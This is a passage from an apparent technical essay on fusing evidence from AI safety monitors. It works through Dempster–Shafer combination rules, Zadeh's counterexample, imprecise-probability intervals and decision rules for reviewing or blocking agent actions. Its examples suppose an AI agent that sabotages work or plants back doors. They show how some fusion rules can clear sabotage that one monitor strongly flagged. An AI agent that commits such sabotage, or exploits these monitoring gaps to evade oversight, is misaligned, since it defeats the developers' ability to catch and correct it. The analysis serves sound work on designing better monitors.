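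The rule also assumes that the sources are independent. Shafer's book required "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", and critics complained that the theory offered no test for this. Shafer replies that Bayesian updating depends on the same kind of judgement, which cannot be derived from the mathematics. In *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, Denœux (2007) states the requirement as a rule that no item of evidence may be counted twice. For sources that may overlap, Denœux proposes a "cautious" rule under which combining a report with itself changes nothing.

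In the example of 10,000 actions, a flag from either monitor translates into a mass of 18/19 (about 0.947) on "harmful" and 1/19 on "don't know". Harm then has a plausibility of 1 and safety a plausibility of 1/19, and their ratio matches the flag's likelihood ratio of 19. A clear puts 18/19 on "safe" and 1/19 on "don't know". When one monitor flags and the other clears, κ is (18/19)², or about 0.90, and Dempster's rule gives 0.486 to each answer and 0.027 to "don't know".

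Taken literally, these masses suggest that about half of the 950 disputed actions are harmful, when only 9.5 are. The masses don't account for how rare harm is. A developer can add this prior as a third source, with 0.01 on "harmful" and 0.99 on "safe". The rule then returns exactly 1% for the disputed actions, and the Bayesian 78.5% when both monitors flag. The theory allows a developer to leave out the prior, but in this example doing so overstates the risk of a disputed action by a factor of about fifty.

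### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic, published the best-known objection to the rule in a 1979 memorandum. In *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986), he brought the argument to AI researchers by presenting the theory as retrieval from a database.

In the counterexample, two equally reliable doctors examine a patient. The first puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a brain tumour. The second puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour. The products are:

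- meningitis and concussion: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, which conflicts;
- meningitis and tumour: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which conflicts;
- tumour and concussion: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which conflicts;
- tumour and tumour: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

The conflict mass is 0.9999. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the remaining 0.0001 by 0.0001, which assigns a belief of 1 to a tumour, although both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

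*DSmT*, a paper that presents a rival theory of the same name, points out that the combined result is a tumour with certainty whatever the sizes of the two small masses, as long as both are positive. This would hold even if each doctor were evenly split between a tumour and a diagnosis the other had ruled out.

The same thing can happen with monitors. Suppose an agent deletes a log file, and the developer lists three explanations: ordinary work, sabotage and a harmless mistake. A judge that reads the agent's reasoning assigns 0.99 to ordinary work and 0.01 to a harmless mistake. A probe assigns 0.99 to sabotage and 0.01 to a harmless mistake. Combining the two with Dempster's rule gives a belief of 1 that the deletion was a harmless mistake. A system that blocks only suspected sabotage would let the agent continue, even though the probe assigned 0.99 to sabotage.

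Bayesian fusion has the same problem. The two monitors' reports can be treated as probabilities for ordinary work, harmless mistake and sabotage, which gives (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0.99). Multiplying them gives (0, 0.0001, 0), which rescales to (0, 1, 0). Under both Dempster's rule and Bayesian fusion, a zero from one monitor rules out the explanation the other favors. Skau and colleagues compare the example to naive Bayes, a standard classifier that multiplies evidence as if it were independent.

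Replacing the zeros with small numbers changes the answer completely. If each monitor gives 0.001 to the explanation it had ruled out and subtracts that amount from the one it rated most likely, multiplication gives 48% each to ordinary work and sabotage and 5% to a harmless mistake. With 0.0001 instead, each explanation gets about a third. The result depends almost entirely on whether the monitors assign 0.001, 0.0001 or zero, and few monitors are calibrated finely enough to tell these apart.

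### The dispute over the result

If the doctors' reports were literally true, certainty would be the right conclusion, because one doctor would have conclusively ruled out concussion and the other meningitis, leaving only a tumour. Haenni defends the rule in *Are alternatives to Dempster's rule of combination real alternatives?* (2002) and in a 2005 paper on Zadeh's example, blaming the way people model the sources. Denœux likewise notes that the rule's apparent failures may come from an incorrect or incomplete description of the problem.

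One possible mistake is to treat the answers as mutually exclusive. Skau and colleagues retell the example with two weather forecasters, one expecting rain and the other snow, and point out that rain and snow can fall together. Similarly, an agent can finish its assigned task and plant a back door in the same piece of code. If the developer allows "ordinary work" and "sabotage" to both be true, the two reports no longer conflict, so κ is zero and Dempster's rule puts 0.9801 on both being true. In that case the monitors were answering different questions, as they would be if one scored a request and the other scored the reply.

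Another mistake is to treat both sources as infallible. Discounting corrects this by multiplying all of a source's masses by its reliability *r* and moving the remaining 1 − *r* to "don't know". It plays the same role as the fault variable in the Bayesian model. If each doctor is 99% reliable, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 0.49 each and the tumour 0.015, down from 1. Haenni and Hartmann show how to combine reports from partly reliable witnesses and sensors within the theory.

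Researchers around Jean Dezert and Albena Tchamova reject this defence and blame the rule itself. In *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*, Florea, Dezert and colleagues complain that the rule's defenders avoid Zadeh's problem by replacing it with a different one. They add that a source's reliability is often unknown, since nobody can measure how good an expert is at a problem that has never come up before. This is a fair point about AI monitors, because a developer can measure a probe's error rate on known attacks but not on a new kind of attack. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts that discounting improves the inputs if analysts apply it fairly, but holds that the rule is still at fault whenever the conflict stays high.

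Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, tested the example with an electrical circuit that has a 6-volt battery, three lamps and two branches, one for each doctor. With only the first branch on, lamps A, B and C receive 32.5, 0 and 3.6 milliamps, or shares of 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The second branch gives the same currents with A and B exchanged. With both branches on, the circuit-simulation software reported 32.5, 32.5 and 6.9 milliamps, or shares of about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Dempster's rule predicts that all the current goes to lamp C. Dezert and colleagues conclude that the rule disagrees with how the two sources combine in nature.

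The experiment shows only that this circuit adds currents. Adding currents and converting them to shares is averaging, so the result had to look like an average. Two lamps can also be lit at once, whereas Zadeh's patient has exactly one disease. Like a linear pool, the circuit gives two agreeing reports no more weight than one.

Dezert and colleagues also object that Dempster's rule departs from Bayes's rule when the prior is informative. The discrepancy comes from double counting the prior, which also affects multiplied scores, and it disappears when the prior is entered only once.

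Tchamova and Dezert make a better argument in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, using a case that does not need high conflict. In the deleted log file example, suppose the judge puts 0.9 on "ordinary work" and 0.1 on "ordinary work or harmless mistake". The probe puts 0.8 on "sabotage", 0.1 on "ordinary work or harmless mistake" and 0.1 on "don't know". The conflict mass κ is 0.8, and the combined masses are exactly the judge's, as if the probe had not reported. If the probe lowers "sabotage" to 0.1 and moves the rest to its other two options, κ drops to 0.1 but the result is the same. Tchamova and Dezert call this the "dictatorial power" of one source. A developer who distrusts Dempster's rule only when κ is high would not notice it in the second case.

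Haenni's reply to Zadeh also applies here. The judge determines the result because it assigns sabotage a plausibility of zero, which amounts to treating the judge as infallible. Discounting the judge to 99% reliability raises the combined belief in sabotage from 0 to 3.8% in the first case. Tchamova and Dezert answer that a source's "impossible" reflects only the information available to that source, and should not override the others. But a source with limited information should assign some mass to "don't know", which the theory allows.

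The example of 10,000 actions supports the same conclusion. In that example, the monitors' error rates are known, their errors are independent, and the prior is included. Under these conditions, Dempster's rule gives the correct probability even though κ is about 0.90. High conflict alone does not make the rule wrong. The rule fails when a report overstates its source's certainty, and developers often cannot tell when one does.

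He, Ma and colleagues (2025) prove in *FNBT* that if Dempster's rule excludes a possibility in a case like Zadeh's, no later evidence can restore it. If ten more monitors each put 0.99 on "sabotage" and 0.01 on "don't know" after the verdict of "harmless mistake", the verdict would still be "harmless mistake" with certainty.

### Where each repair sends the conflict

Most of the proposed replacements keep Dempster's multiplication and change only what happens to κ. Pichon, Destercke and Burger describe combination rules by what they assume about the sources. Dempster's rule, for example, assumes that every source is both truthful and relevant. For the two doctors, the alternatives give:

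| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on the empty set |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on "don't know" |
| Dubois–Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0099 on each other pair |
| PCR5 | 0.49985 | 0.49985 | 0.0003 | none |
| Discounting to 0.9, then Dempster | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 on "don't know" |

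Philippe Smets's transferable belief model (Smets, 1990) leaves the conflict on the empty set, where the multiplication put it. Smets distinguishes a closed world, in which the list of possibilities is complete, from an open world, in which the truth may be missing from the list. Under the open-world reading, the 0.9999 suggests that the patient has some fourth disease. For the deleted log file, the conflict would suggest an explanation the developer had not listed, such as an outsider controlling the agent's account.

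Skau and colleagues reach a similar result without putting mass on the empty set, by representing what each source rules out. If one doctor says "not concussion, and probably not a tumour" and the other says "not meningitis, and probably not a tumour", 0.9999 of the combined mass goes to "something not on the list". This fits a new kind of attack, but a faulty probe would produce the same number, and the unlisted possibility explains the conflict only if both sources really would have ruled out the listed ones.

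Smets's rule does not depend on the order of the sources, but its conflict mass, κ, never shrinks as reports accumulate. Two monitors that put 0.2 each on opposite verdicts and the rest on "don't know" produce a κ of 0.04, while ten such monitors, five on each side, produce 0.45. He and colleagues add that mass on the empty set gives users no indication of what the missing possibility is.

Ronald Yager's rule moves κ to "don't know", on the assumption that conflicting reports leave the analyst no better informed. This discards too much in the doctors' case, because both considered a tumour unlikely, yet the rule gives it a plausibility of 1, slightly higher than that of meningitis or concussion.

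Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assume instead that when two sources conflict, at least one of them is right. If one doctor's report supports meningitis and the other's supports concussion, their rule assigns the 0.9801 to "meningitis or concussion". A tumour has a plausibility of only about 0.02. This preserves what the doctors agree on, but the result is less specific than either report, and it is wrong if both sources are wrong. On a yes-or-no question, "harmful or safe" is the same as "don't know", so this rule and Yager's give identical results.

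The fifth proportional conflict redistribution rule, PCR5, returns each conflicting product to the two sets that produced it, in proportion to the masses they had. The 0.9801 comes from two masses of 0.99, so meningitis and concussion get 0.49005 each. Of the 0.0099 from meningitis and tumour, meningitis gets 99% and the tumour 1%. The formula for two sources is

*m*(A) = *m*₁₂(A) + sum over every B that has nothing in common with A of [ *m*₁(A)² *m*₂(B) / (*m*₁(A) + *m*₂(B)) + *m*₂(A)² *m*₁(B) / (*m*₂(A) + *m*₁(B)) ],

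where *m*₁₂(A) is the total product that falls on A before any rescaling. The rule assumes that each source deserves credit in proportion to how strongly it commits itself, which rewards an overconfident monitor. Florea and colleagues note that on Zadeh's example it behaves much like an average.

That behaviour is a problem when one of the inputs is a base rate. For a disputed action among the 10,000, PCR5 first assigns a mass of about 0.499 each to "harmful" and "safe". Combining this with the 1% prior then gives "harmful" a mass of 17%, which implies 162 harmful actions among the 950 disputed ones instead of 9.5. PCR5 avoids Zadeh's paradox, but it averages the prior in as if it were another opinion, which produces a large error in a case where Dempster's rule is exact.

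Discounting assumes that the sources conflict because at least one is unreliable, and that the developer knows roughly how reliable each one is. The result can depend heavily on these reliability estimates. If both doctors have a reliability of 0.9, meningitis and concussion tie at 0.469. If the second doctor's reliability is 0.99, concussion rises to 0.90 and meningitis falls to 0.08. A developer would need many test cases to tell a 90% reliable monitor from a 99% reliable one under realistic conditions.

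Florea and colleagues compared several of these rules in a simulation. A sensor sent 25 reports about a ship or aircraft that could be any of 135 targets, and 30% of the reports were false. Dempster's rule, Dubois and Prade's rule, PCR5 and a fourth rule all identified the right target. Dempster's rule gave that target almost all the probability, while the others left a high probability on a near-identical target that differed in a single radar or radio emitter. Florea and colleagues count this near-certainty against Dempster's rule, even though the target was correct. It would take many repeated runs to show how often the rule gives such a high probability to a wrong target.

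### When the order of reports changes the verdict

Dempster's and Smets's rules give the same result regardless of the order in which sources are combined, with or without discounting beforehand. Denœux observes that the alternatives designed to manage conflict generally lack this property, which matters when monitors report at different times.

Suppose two judges each put 0.99 on "ordinary work" and 0.01 on "harmless mistake", while a probe puts 0.99 on "sabotage" and 0.01 on "harmless mistake". The system applies Yager's rule each time a report arrives. If the probe reports second, it conflicts with the first judge, and the rule moves almost all the weight to "don't know". Almost nothing is then left to contradict the second judge, so the result is 0.99 on "ordinary work". If the probe reports last, the result is 0.98 on "don't know" and 0.02 on "sabotage". The same three reports can therefore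 support either letting the agent continue or stopping it, depending on which monitor reports last.

A developer using Yager's rule can avoid this by carrying the raw products forward and moving κ to "don't know" only after the last report. The three reports combined then give 0.999999 to "don't know". Florea and colleagues call rules that allow this kind of repair quasi-associative. They include Dubois and Prade's rule, but He and colleagues disagree. Dubois and Prade's rule depends on which possibilities clashed, and the total κ does not record that.

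Designers can overlook the problem even when the stakes are high. *On Kenn's Rule of Combination Applied to Breast Cancer Precision Therapy* (Dezert and Tchamova, 2023) examines a new rule for combining evidence about treatment. The rule's designers had claimed that the grouping of sources did not affect the result. A simple counterexample disproves this, so the recommendations depend on an arbitrary choice of the order in which sources are combined.

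### Classifiers that know different categories

The zeros in Zadeh's counterexample also appear in machine learning when developers train classifiers on different sets of categories. In an example from He and colleagues, two companies that will not share their data have each trained a classifier to recognise iris species. One classifier covers only setosa and versicolor, and the other covers only versicolor and virginica. If the first assigns nearly all its probability to setosa and the second assigns nearly all its probability to virginica, Dempster's rule identifies the flower as versicolor, because it is the only species both classifiers cover.

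Their method reinterprets each report before combining them. A classifier that wasn't trained on virginica cannot provide evidence against it, so its report of "setosa" means "not versicolor", which leaves setosa or virginica. The method extends the list of categories to include all those that either classifier was trained on, reassigns the masses accordingly, and then applies Dempster's rule.

In Zadeh's example, the method assumes that the first doctor never considered concussion and the second never considered meningitis. Both main diagnoses then become "not a tumour", and Dempster's rule gives 0.9801 to "meningitis or concussion", 0.0099 to each of those diagnoses alone and 0.0001 to a tumour. The conflict mass is zero. He and colleagues report that the method outperformed existing ones on real classification datasets.

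A developer could use the same approach to combine a classifier trained to recognise malware with one trained to recognise fraud. The approach would be a mistake for a monitor that had looked for sabotage and found none, because it would treat that finding as a gap in the monitor's training. The developer therefore has to record which categories each monitor can detect, since the masses alone don't show whether a monitor ruled out a category or was not trained to detect it.

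### What a later safety check can see

A safety check usually runs after fusion and receives only the combined result. For the deleted log file, where one monitor is 99% sure of ordinary work and the other is 99% sure of sabotage, the check would find these values for sabotage:

| Rule | Belief | Plausibility | Betting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
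| Yager | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.333 |
| Dubois–Prade | 0 | 0.990 | 0.495 |
| PCR5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Discounting to 0.9, then Dempster | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.486 |

A check that blocks an action when belief in sabotage exceeds 0.1 would allow this action under the first four rules. A check on plausibility with the same threshold would block it under the last four.

*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) explains the counterintuitive result by saying that Dempster's rule "simply gets rid of contradiction". The rule gives the same output for the log file as it would for two monitors that were both certain of a harmless mistake.

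Smets's rule is the only one of the six that keeps the conflict as a separate quantity, but the developer has to read that quantity before the masses are rescaled. In Denœux's description of the transferable belief model, a decision-maker rescales the masses to remove the empty set, then computes betting probabilities. Dempster's rule uses the same rescaling, so this step gives the harmless mistake a probability of 1 again. A developer who checked only the betting probabilities would see nothing unusual, even though the mass on the empty set was 0.9999 before rescaling.

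The other rules produce results that could have more than one cause. Yager's rule gives almost the same result when both monitors have timed out, so the check can't distinguish strong opposing evidence from no evidence. Dubois and Prade's rule shows which explanations are in dispute, but a single monitor that couldn't tell ordinary work from sabotage would produce nearly the same masses. PCR5 makes the conflict look like an evenly balanced probability, with no gap between belief and plausibility to show that anything is missing. Discounting leaves 0.053 on "don't know", far less than the dispute would suggest.

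Developers can keep this information with almost no extra work, because these methods all compute the conflicting products already. If developers log κ next to the fused verdict, a later check can use it, whether or not κ is a good measure of conflict. They should compute κ from the original reports, because discounting both monitors to 0.9 lowers it from 0.9999 to 0.81, and the method of He and colleagues lowers it to zero.

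## Imprecise probability and intervals that widen under conflict

In Dempster–Shafer theory, belief and plausibility act as lower and upper bounds on a probability. Imprecise probability gets such bounds from a set of ordinary probability distributions, called a credal set, which is used when the evidence does not single out one distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee in which every member has a precise opinion. An event's lower probability is the lowest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest.

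New evidence calls for the generalised Bayes rule, which updates every member separately and then takes the new extremes:

lower P(A | E) = minimum of P(A and E) / P(E) over every P in the set,

upper P(A | E) = maximum of P(A and E) / P(E) over every P in the set.

Suppose the developer in the example of 10,000 actions does not know how common harm is, and allows for any prior from 0.1% to 5%. Each flag still has a likelihood ratio of 19.

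| Reports | Lower probability of harm | Upper probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 27% | 95% |
| They disagree | 0.1% | 5% |
| Neither flags | 0.0003% | 0.015% |

When the monitors disagree, their reports cancel and the interval does not change. It is much narrower than the interval when both monitors raise a flag. Conflict does not automatically widen an interval, and it does not do so here because the credal set represents uncertainty about the base rate but not about the monitors.

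A developer might express complete ignorance by including every prior from 0 to 100%. Under the generalised Bayes rule, evidence then never narrows the range, because a prior of exactly 0 or 100% never moves, and priors close enough to either end can offset any amount of evidence. The encyclopedia's term for this problem is belief inertia. Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory, replied that priors close to complete ignorance can still give reasonable results. For instance, with a range of 0.1% to 99.9%, two flags raise the lower probability to 27%.

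### When the data contradict the prior

Most statistical work on making intervals respond to conflict deals with prior-data conflict, in which the observations would be very surprising if the prior were right. A developer could face this when a monitor that did well in the laboratory starts working on real traffic. The prior comes from the laboratory record, and the data from the first flags that people review.

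Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011), in *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences*, analyse the simplest version, estimating the chance of success from a few trials. For the monitor, a success is a flag that a reviewer confirms. The usual prior is conjugate, which means that updating changes its parameters but not its mathematical form. It has a guess y₀ for the success rate and a strength n₀, which is the number of earlier observations that the guess is worth. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the estimate is

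y = (n₀y₀ + s) / (n₀ + n).

The updated estimate is a weighted average of the guess and the observed rate, so it doesn't show whether the two conflicted. Suppose one developer expects reviewers to confirm 50% of flags and gives that guess the weight of 10 observations. Reviewers then confirm 5 out of 10. Another developer expects 20%, with the same weight, and reviewers confirm 8 out of 10. Both developers end up with the same distribution, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, although the second developer's guess was far from the observed rate. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, call this "a false sense of certainty".

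Replacing the single prior with a set of priors does not necessarily make the interval widen under conflict. *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference* (Walter and Augustin, 2009) showed that existing models of this kind did not respond to the size of the conflict. Those models varied the prior guess but kept the prior strength fixed. Letting both vary makes the interval wider when the data and the prior conflict.

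Walter and colleagues' numerical case uses guesses from 0.4 to 0.7, strengths from 1 to 5, and six trials. The table compares it with two models of fixed strength:

| Prior | 3 successes in 6 | 6 successes in 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess 0.55, strength 5 | 0.52 (standard deviation 0.14) | 0.80 (standard deviation 0.12) |
| Guesses 0.4–0.7, strength 5 | 0.45–0.59 (width 0.14) | 0.73–0.86 (width 0.14) |
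| Guesses 0.4–0.7, strengths 1–5 | 0.45–0.59 (width 0.14) | 0.73–0.96 (width 0.23) |

Six successes out of six contradict all of these guesses, but the estimate from the single prior becomes slightly more confident. The interval from the set with fixed strength moves upward without widening. In the last row, the interval widens because the estimates from the weakest priors move almost all the way to the observed success rate, while those from the strongest priors move less.

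Walter and Coolen give the width as a formula. If n₋ and n₊ are the lowest and highest strengths, y₋ and y₊ are the lowest and highest guesses, and *d* is the distance from the observed rate to the nearest guess, then

width = n₊(y₊ − y₋) / (n₊ + n) + d × n(n₊ − n₋) / [(n₋ + n)(n₊ + n)].

The second term measures the response to conflict. It is zero for three successes out of six, because 0.5 lies within the range of guesses. For six out of six, *d* is 0.3 and the term adds 0.09. If the strength is fixed, n₊ equals n₋ and the term is zero for any data.

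Walter and colleagues object that the interval begins to widen as soon as the observed rate leaves the range of guesses, however few trials there have been. A single trial always gives a rate of 0 or 1, so it nearly always counts as a conflict. They also find it "somewhat picky" to treat 7 successes out of 10 as contradicting a guess of 0.6. Another problem is that the interval narrows again as data accumulate. After 600 successes in 600 trials, it is less than half a percentage point wide, although the guesses were just as wrong. This is reasonable for estimating the rate, which the data now determine closely, but a developer who watched only the width would no longer see that the laboratory results had been misleading.

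Walter (2013), in *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict*, reviews a reliability engineering example with the same pattern. Kathleen Whitcomb combined an expert's bounds on a component's mean time to failure with hypothetical test results. When two or six results contradicted the expert, the final bounds were wider than the expert's, and widest at six, where the expert and the data seem to have had similar weight. With ten contradictory results, the data dominated and the bounds narrowed. Oddly, they were narrower than after ten results that were supposed to agree with the expert. Walter suspects this came from the expert's particular bounds or from allowing only seven possible failure times.

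### Pooling monitors by union or intersection

A developer can also give each monitor its own credal set and pool the sets. Suppose two judges read the same transcript of an agent's work. The lenient judge's set puts the chance of harm between 1% and 5%, and the strict judge's between 40% and 60%.

Union pooling keeps every distribution from both sets, so the chance of harm lies between 1% and 60%. Walter and colleagues get the same bounds by averaging the two sources with every possible weight from 0 to 1. They describe the result as the most conservative inference with which no source disagrees. They also consider narrowing the range of weights so that each source has some influence. If the strict judge's weight must be between 0.25 and 0.75, the pooled interval shrinks to about 11–46%.

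Averaging adds distributions that neither judge proposed, such as one with a 20% chance of harm, and it can lose a point on which the judges agree. Suppose both judges treat harm from two actions as independent, but one gives each action a 1/3 chance of harm and the other gives each 2/3. An equal average gives each action a 1/2 chance, so the chance that both are harmful would be 1/4 if they were still independent. The judges' own figures for that event average to 5/18, so the averaged distribution loses the independence they agreed on. The encyclopedia uses these numbers to argue that a set of distributions represents a divided group better than an average does. The set has this advantage only if the developer stores the original distributions without the averages between them.

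Intersection pooling keeps only the distributions that both sets contain. If the judges' intervals were 1–20% and 10–60%, the intersection would be 10–20%, which is narrower than either. The original intervals of 1–5% and 40–60% don't overlap, so their intersection is empty. An empty intersection gives no probability to act on, but it shows that at least one of the sets excludes the truth.

*Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) combines prior information with data by intersecting a set from each. The analyst cannot guarantee that the two sets overlap, because that depends on the data. The paper proves that the combined inferences are still valid if the statistical model is right, and concludes that empty intersections should be too rare to worry about. An empty intersection is therefore a useful alarm for a developer if the monitors'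 sets are wide enough to contain the truth almost all the time. Monitors whose sets are much too narrow would trigger the alarm constantly.

Both methods suit sources that have seen the same evidence. If the two judges had independent evidence and each started from a prior of 1%, the developer should pair every distribution in one set with every distribution in the other, combine each pair with Bayes's rule, and count the prior once. This gives 40–89%. The lenient judge's 1–5% is no lower than the prior, so it provides no evidence against harm, and the union's lower bound of 1% would be far too low. *Information Fusion on Belief Networks* (2020) studies this kind of pairing and notes that Dempster's rule, applied to credal sets, leaves out some of the distributions that the pairing produces.

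### Dilation

An interval can also widen when no sources disagree. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives a simple example with two coins. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads with an unknown probability *p* anywhere from 0 to 1. Before either toss, the chance that the two results match is

½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*) = ½,

whatever *p* is, so every member of the credal set agrees on 50%. If the first coin lands heads, a match requires heads on the second, which has probability *p*. The interval is now 0 to 100%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance of a match is 1 − *p*, and the interval is again 0 to 100%. This is dilation: the interval becomes wider whatever the observation turns out to be.

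The same thing can happen with one AI monitor. Suppose the prior probability of harm is known to be 1% and the monitor flags 5% of safe actions, a rate the developer can measure on ordinary traffic. Its detection rate against a new kind of attack might be anywhere from 2% to 95%, because the attacker may have learned to look more innocent than a typical user. If the monitor flags an action, the probability of harm goes from exactly 1% to an interval of 0.4–16%. If it doesn't, the interval is 0.05–1.03%. Both intervals contain the original 1%, so the developer's estimate becomes less precise either way.

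Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, cite a theorem that dilation under the generalised Bayes rule requires the credal set to include a distribution in which the observation and the event are independent. For the monitor, this is the distribution with a 5% detection rate, where a flag is equally likely on harmful and safe actions. If the developer could show that the monitor always detects at least 10% of attacks, a flag could only raise the probability of harm and a clear could only lower it.

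The philosopher Roger White treats dilation as evidence that imprecise probability is defective. He argues that someone who knows that every possible result of the first toss will lead to an interval of 0 to 100% should hold that interval already. The usual reply is that the intervals after heads and after tails are the same but come from different sets. For a member with *p* = 0.9, the chance of a match is 90% after heads and 10% after tails, which average to the original 50%. Every member therefore updates sensibly, and the apparent contradiction arises only when the set is reduced to its two end points. A monitoring system that stores only the end points discards the information needed to see this.

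Eva and Stern argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that dilation is not just an artefact of imprecise probability, since similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories. Other researchers have tried to avoid dilation. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* adds layers of probability over the credal set, and *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies alternative updating rules that can narrow intervals.

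### The generalised Bayes rule and Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule can also update a credal set, if a mass function can represent the set. The generalised Bayes rule finds the largest value of P(A and E)/P(E), using the same distribution in the numerator and denominator. Dempster's rule divides the largest P(A and E) by the largest P(E), and these may come from different distributions. Gong and Meng prove that the interval from Dempster's rule always lies within the one from the generalised Bayes rule.

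Their comparison includes three well-known puzzles and an invented election poll:

- A boxer and a wrestler are about to fight, and nothing is known about who is better. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both events reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.
- One of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, will receive parole, each with probability 1/3. A guard truthfully tells A that B will be executed. If A is the one to be paroled, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows how the guard would choose.
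- In the poll, 40% of people give both their party and their preferred candidate, 20% give only one, 20% give only the other, and 20% give neither. Support for a candidate is therefore between 30% and 70%, and the analyst then learns a voter's party.

| Event | Before | Generalised Bayes rule | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin landed heads | 50% | 0–100% | 50% |
| The boxer won | 0–100% | 0–100% | 50% |
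| Prisoner A lives | 33% | 0–50% | 50% |
| The voter supports the candidate | 30–70% | 17–83% | 29–71% |

The remaining puzzle is Simpson's paradox, in which one treatment does better than another in every group of patients but worse overall. Gong and Meng show that it arises from comparing treatments given to different mixes of patients.

In the boxing case, Dempster's rule gives the boxer a precise 50% chance of winning despite complete ignorance about the fighters, while the generalised Bayes rule leaves us completely ignorant about the coin too. Gong and Meng explain that the answers suit different readings of the witness's report. If the witness saw two results that happened to match, the coin gives no information about which fighter is better, and the generalised Bayes answer is reasonable. If the coin decides the fight, the boxer's chance is 50%, as Dempster's rule gives.

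The prisoner example also shows a worse problem with Dempster's rule. By symmetry, A's chance would also have risen from 33% to 50% if the guard had named C, so A knows beforehand that it will rise whatever the guard says. A gambler who used these probabilities to bet before and after the guard spoke would accept a combination of bets that loses money for certain, which statisticians call sure loss. The generalised Bayes rule never causes sure loss, but it is more prone to dilation, and someone who starts in complete ignorance cannot learn anything by using it. Gong and Meng conclude that none of the three rules they studied both avoids sure loss and allows learning from complete ignorance.

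They consider dilation troubling when an interval is meant to estimate a true probability, because data are usually collected to narrow the estimate. It matters less when the interval represents the prices at which someone would bet, since a wider interval only means declining more bets. A developer who uses intervals to decide when to call for human review is closer to the betting case.

In monitoring, a wide interval does not prove conflict. An interval of 1–60% could come from the lenient and strict judges, whose estimates are incompatible. It could also come from two judges that both returned 1–60% because the transcript was incomplete, or from a single monitor with unknown error rates. Walley tentatively suggested using the width to measure how much evidence there is, but the encyclopedia objects that the interval may be wide even when there is plenty of evidence, as when two equally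 reliable witnesses contradict each other. A narrow interval does not rule out conflict either, since the disputed actions among the 10,000 had an interval of only 0.1–5%.

### Choosing an action when the chance of harm is 1–60%

Suppose that allowing a harmful action causes a loss of 100 units, blocking a safe one causes a loss of 10, and sending an action to a human reviewer causes a loss of 3. The reviewer always decides correctly, and correct decisions add no further loss. If the chance of harm is *p*, the expected loss is 100*p* for allowing the action, 10(1 − *p*) for blocking it, and 3 for review.

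| Option | Cost if harm is 1% likely | Cost if harm is 60% likely | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Review | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Block | 9.9 | 4 | 9.9 |

The worst-case rule picks the option whose highest expected loss over the credal set is lowest. It sends this action to review. If no reviewer is available, it blocks the action.

A more permissive rule, associated with Walley, rejects an option only if some other option is better under every member of the set. Review is always better than blocking, so the rule rejects blocking. The developer may choose either of the other two options, because allowing the action is better when the chance of harm is below 3% and review is better above that.

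Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, is stricter because it keeps an option only if it is best under at least one probability in the set. The two rules give different results if the loss from review is 9.5 instead of 3. Allowing is then best below a 9.1% chance of harm and blocking is best above it, so review is never best and Levi's rule rejects it. Walley's rule keeps review because neither allowing nor blocking beats it across the whole interval.

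Critics can fairly say the worst-case rule is too cautious, because one pessimistic distribution can determine the decision. If the true chance of harm for the 950 disputed actions is 1%, reviewing them all has an expected loss of 2,850 units, three times the 950 from allowing them all. But if the true chance is 60%, the expected loss from allowing them all rises to 57,000. Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on whether the developer has good reason to keep the 60% in the set. A developer who knows the monitors' error rates and the base rate, as in the original example, has no good reason to keep it.

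The worst-case rule is also not inherently biased towards restriction. If blocking a safe action caused a loss of 100 units, perhaps because the agent was running a hospital's systems, the worst case would be 99 for blocking and 60 for allowing, so the rule would allow the action if no reviewer were available. A method that only limits the possible harm under the most cautious hypothesis would not reach this result, because it leaves out the loss from blocking.

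Dilation can make someone who follows the worst-case rule better off avoiding free information. A bet that the two coins will match wins 15 or loses 10, and has an expected gain of 2.5 before the first toss. After that toss, whatever the result, the worst-case expectation is a loss of 10, so they would take the bet before looking and refuse it afterwards. With a single precise probability, free information never has a negative expected value. According to the encyclopedia, Bradley and Steele argue that a version of this result partly holds for imprecise probabilities.

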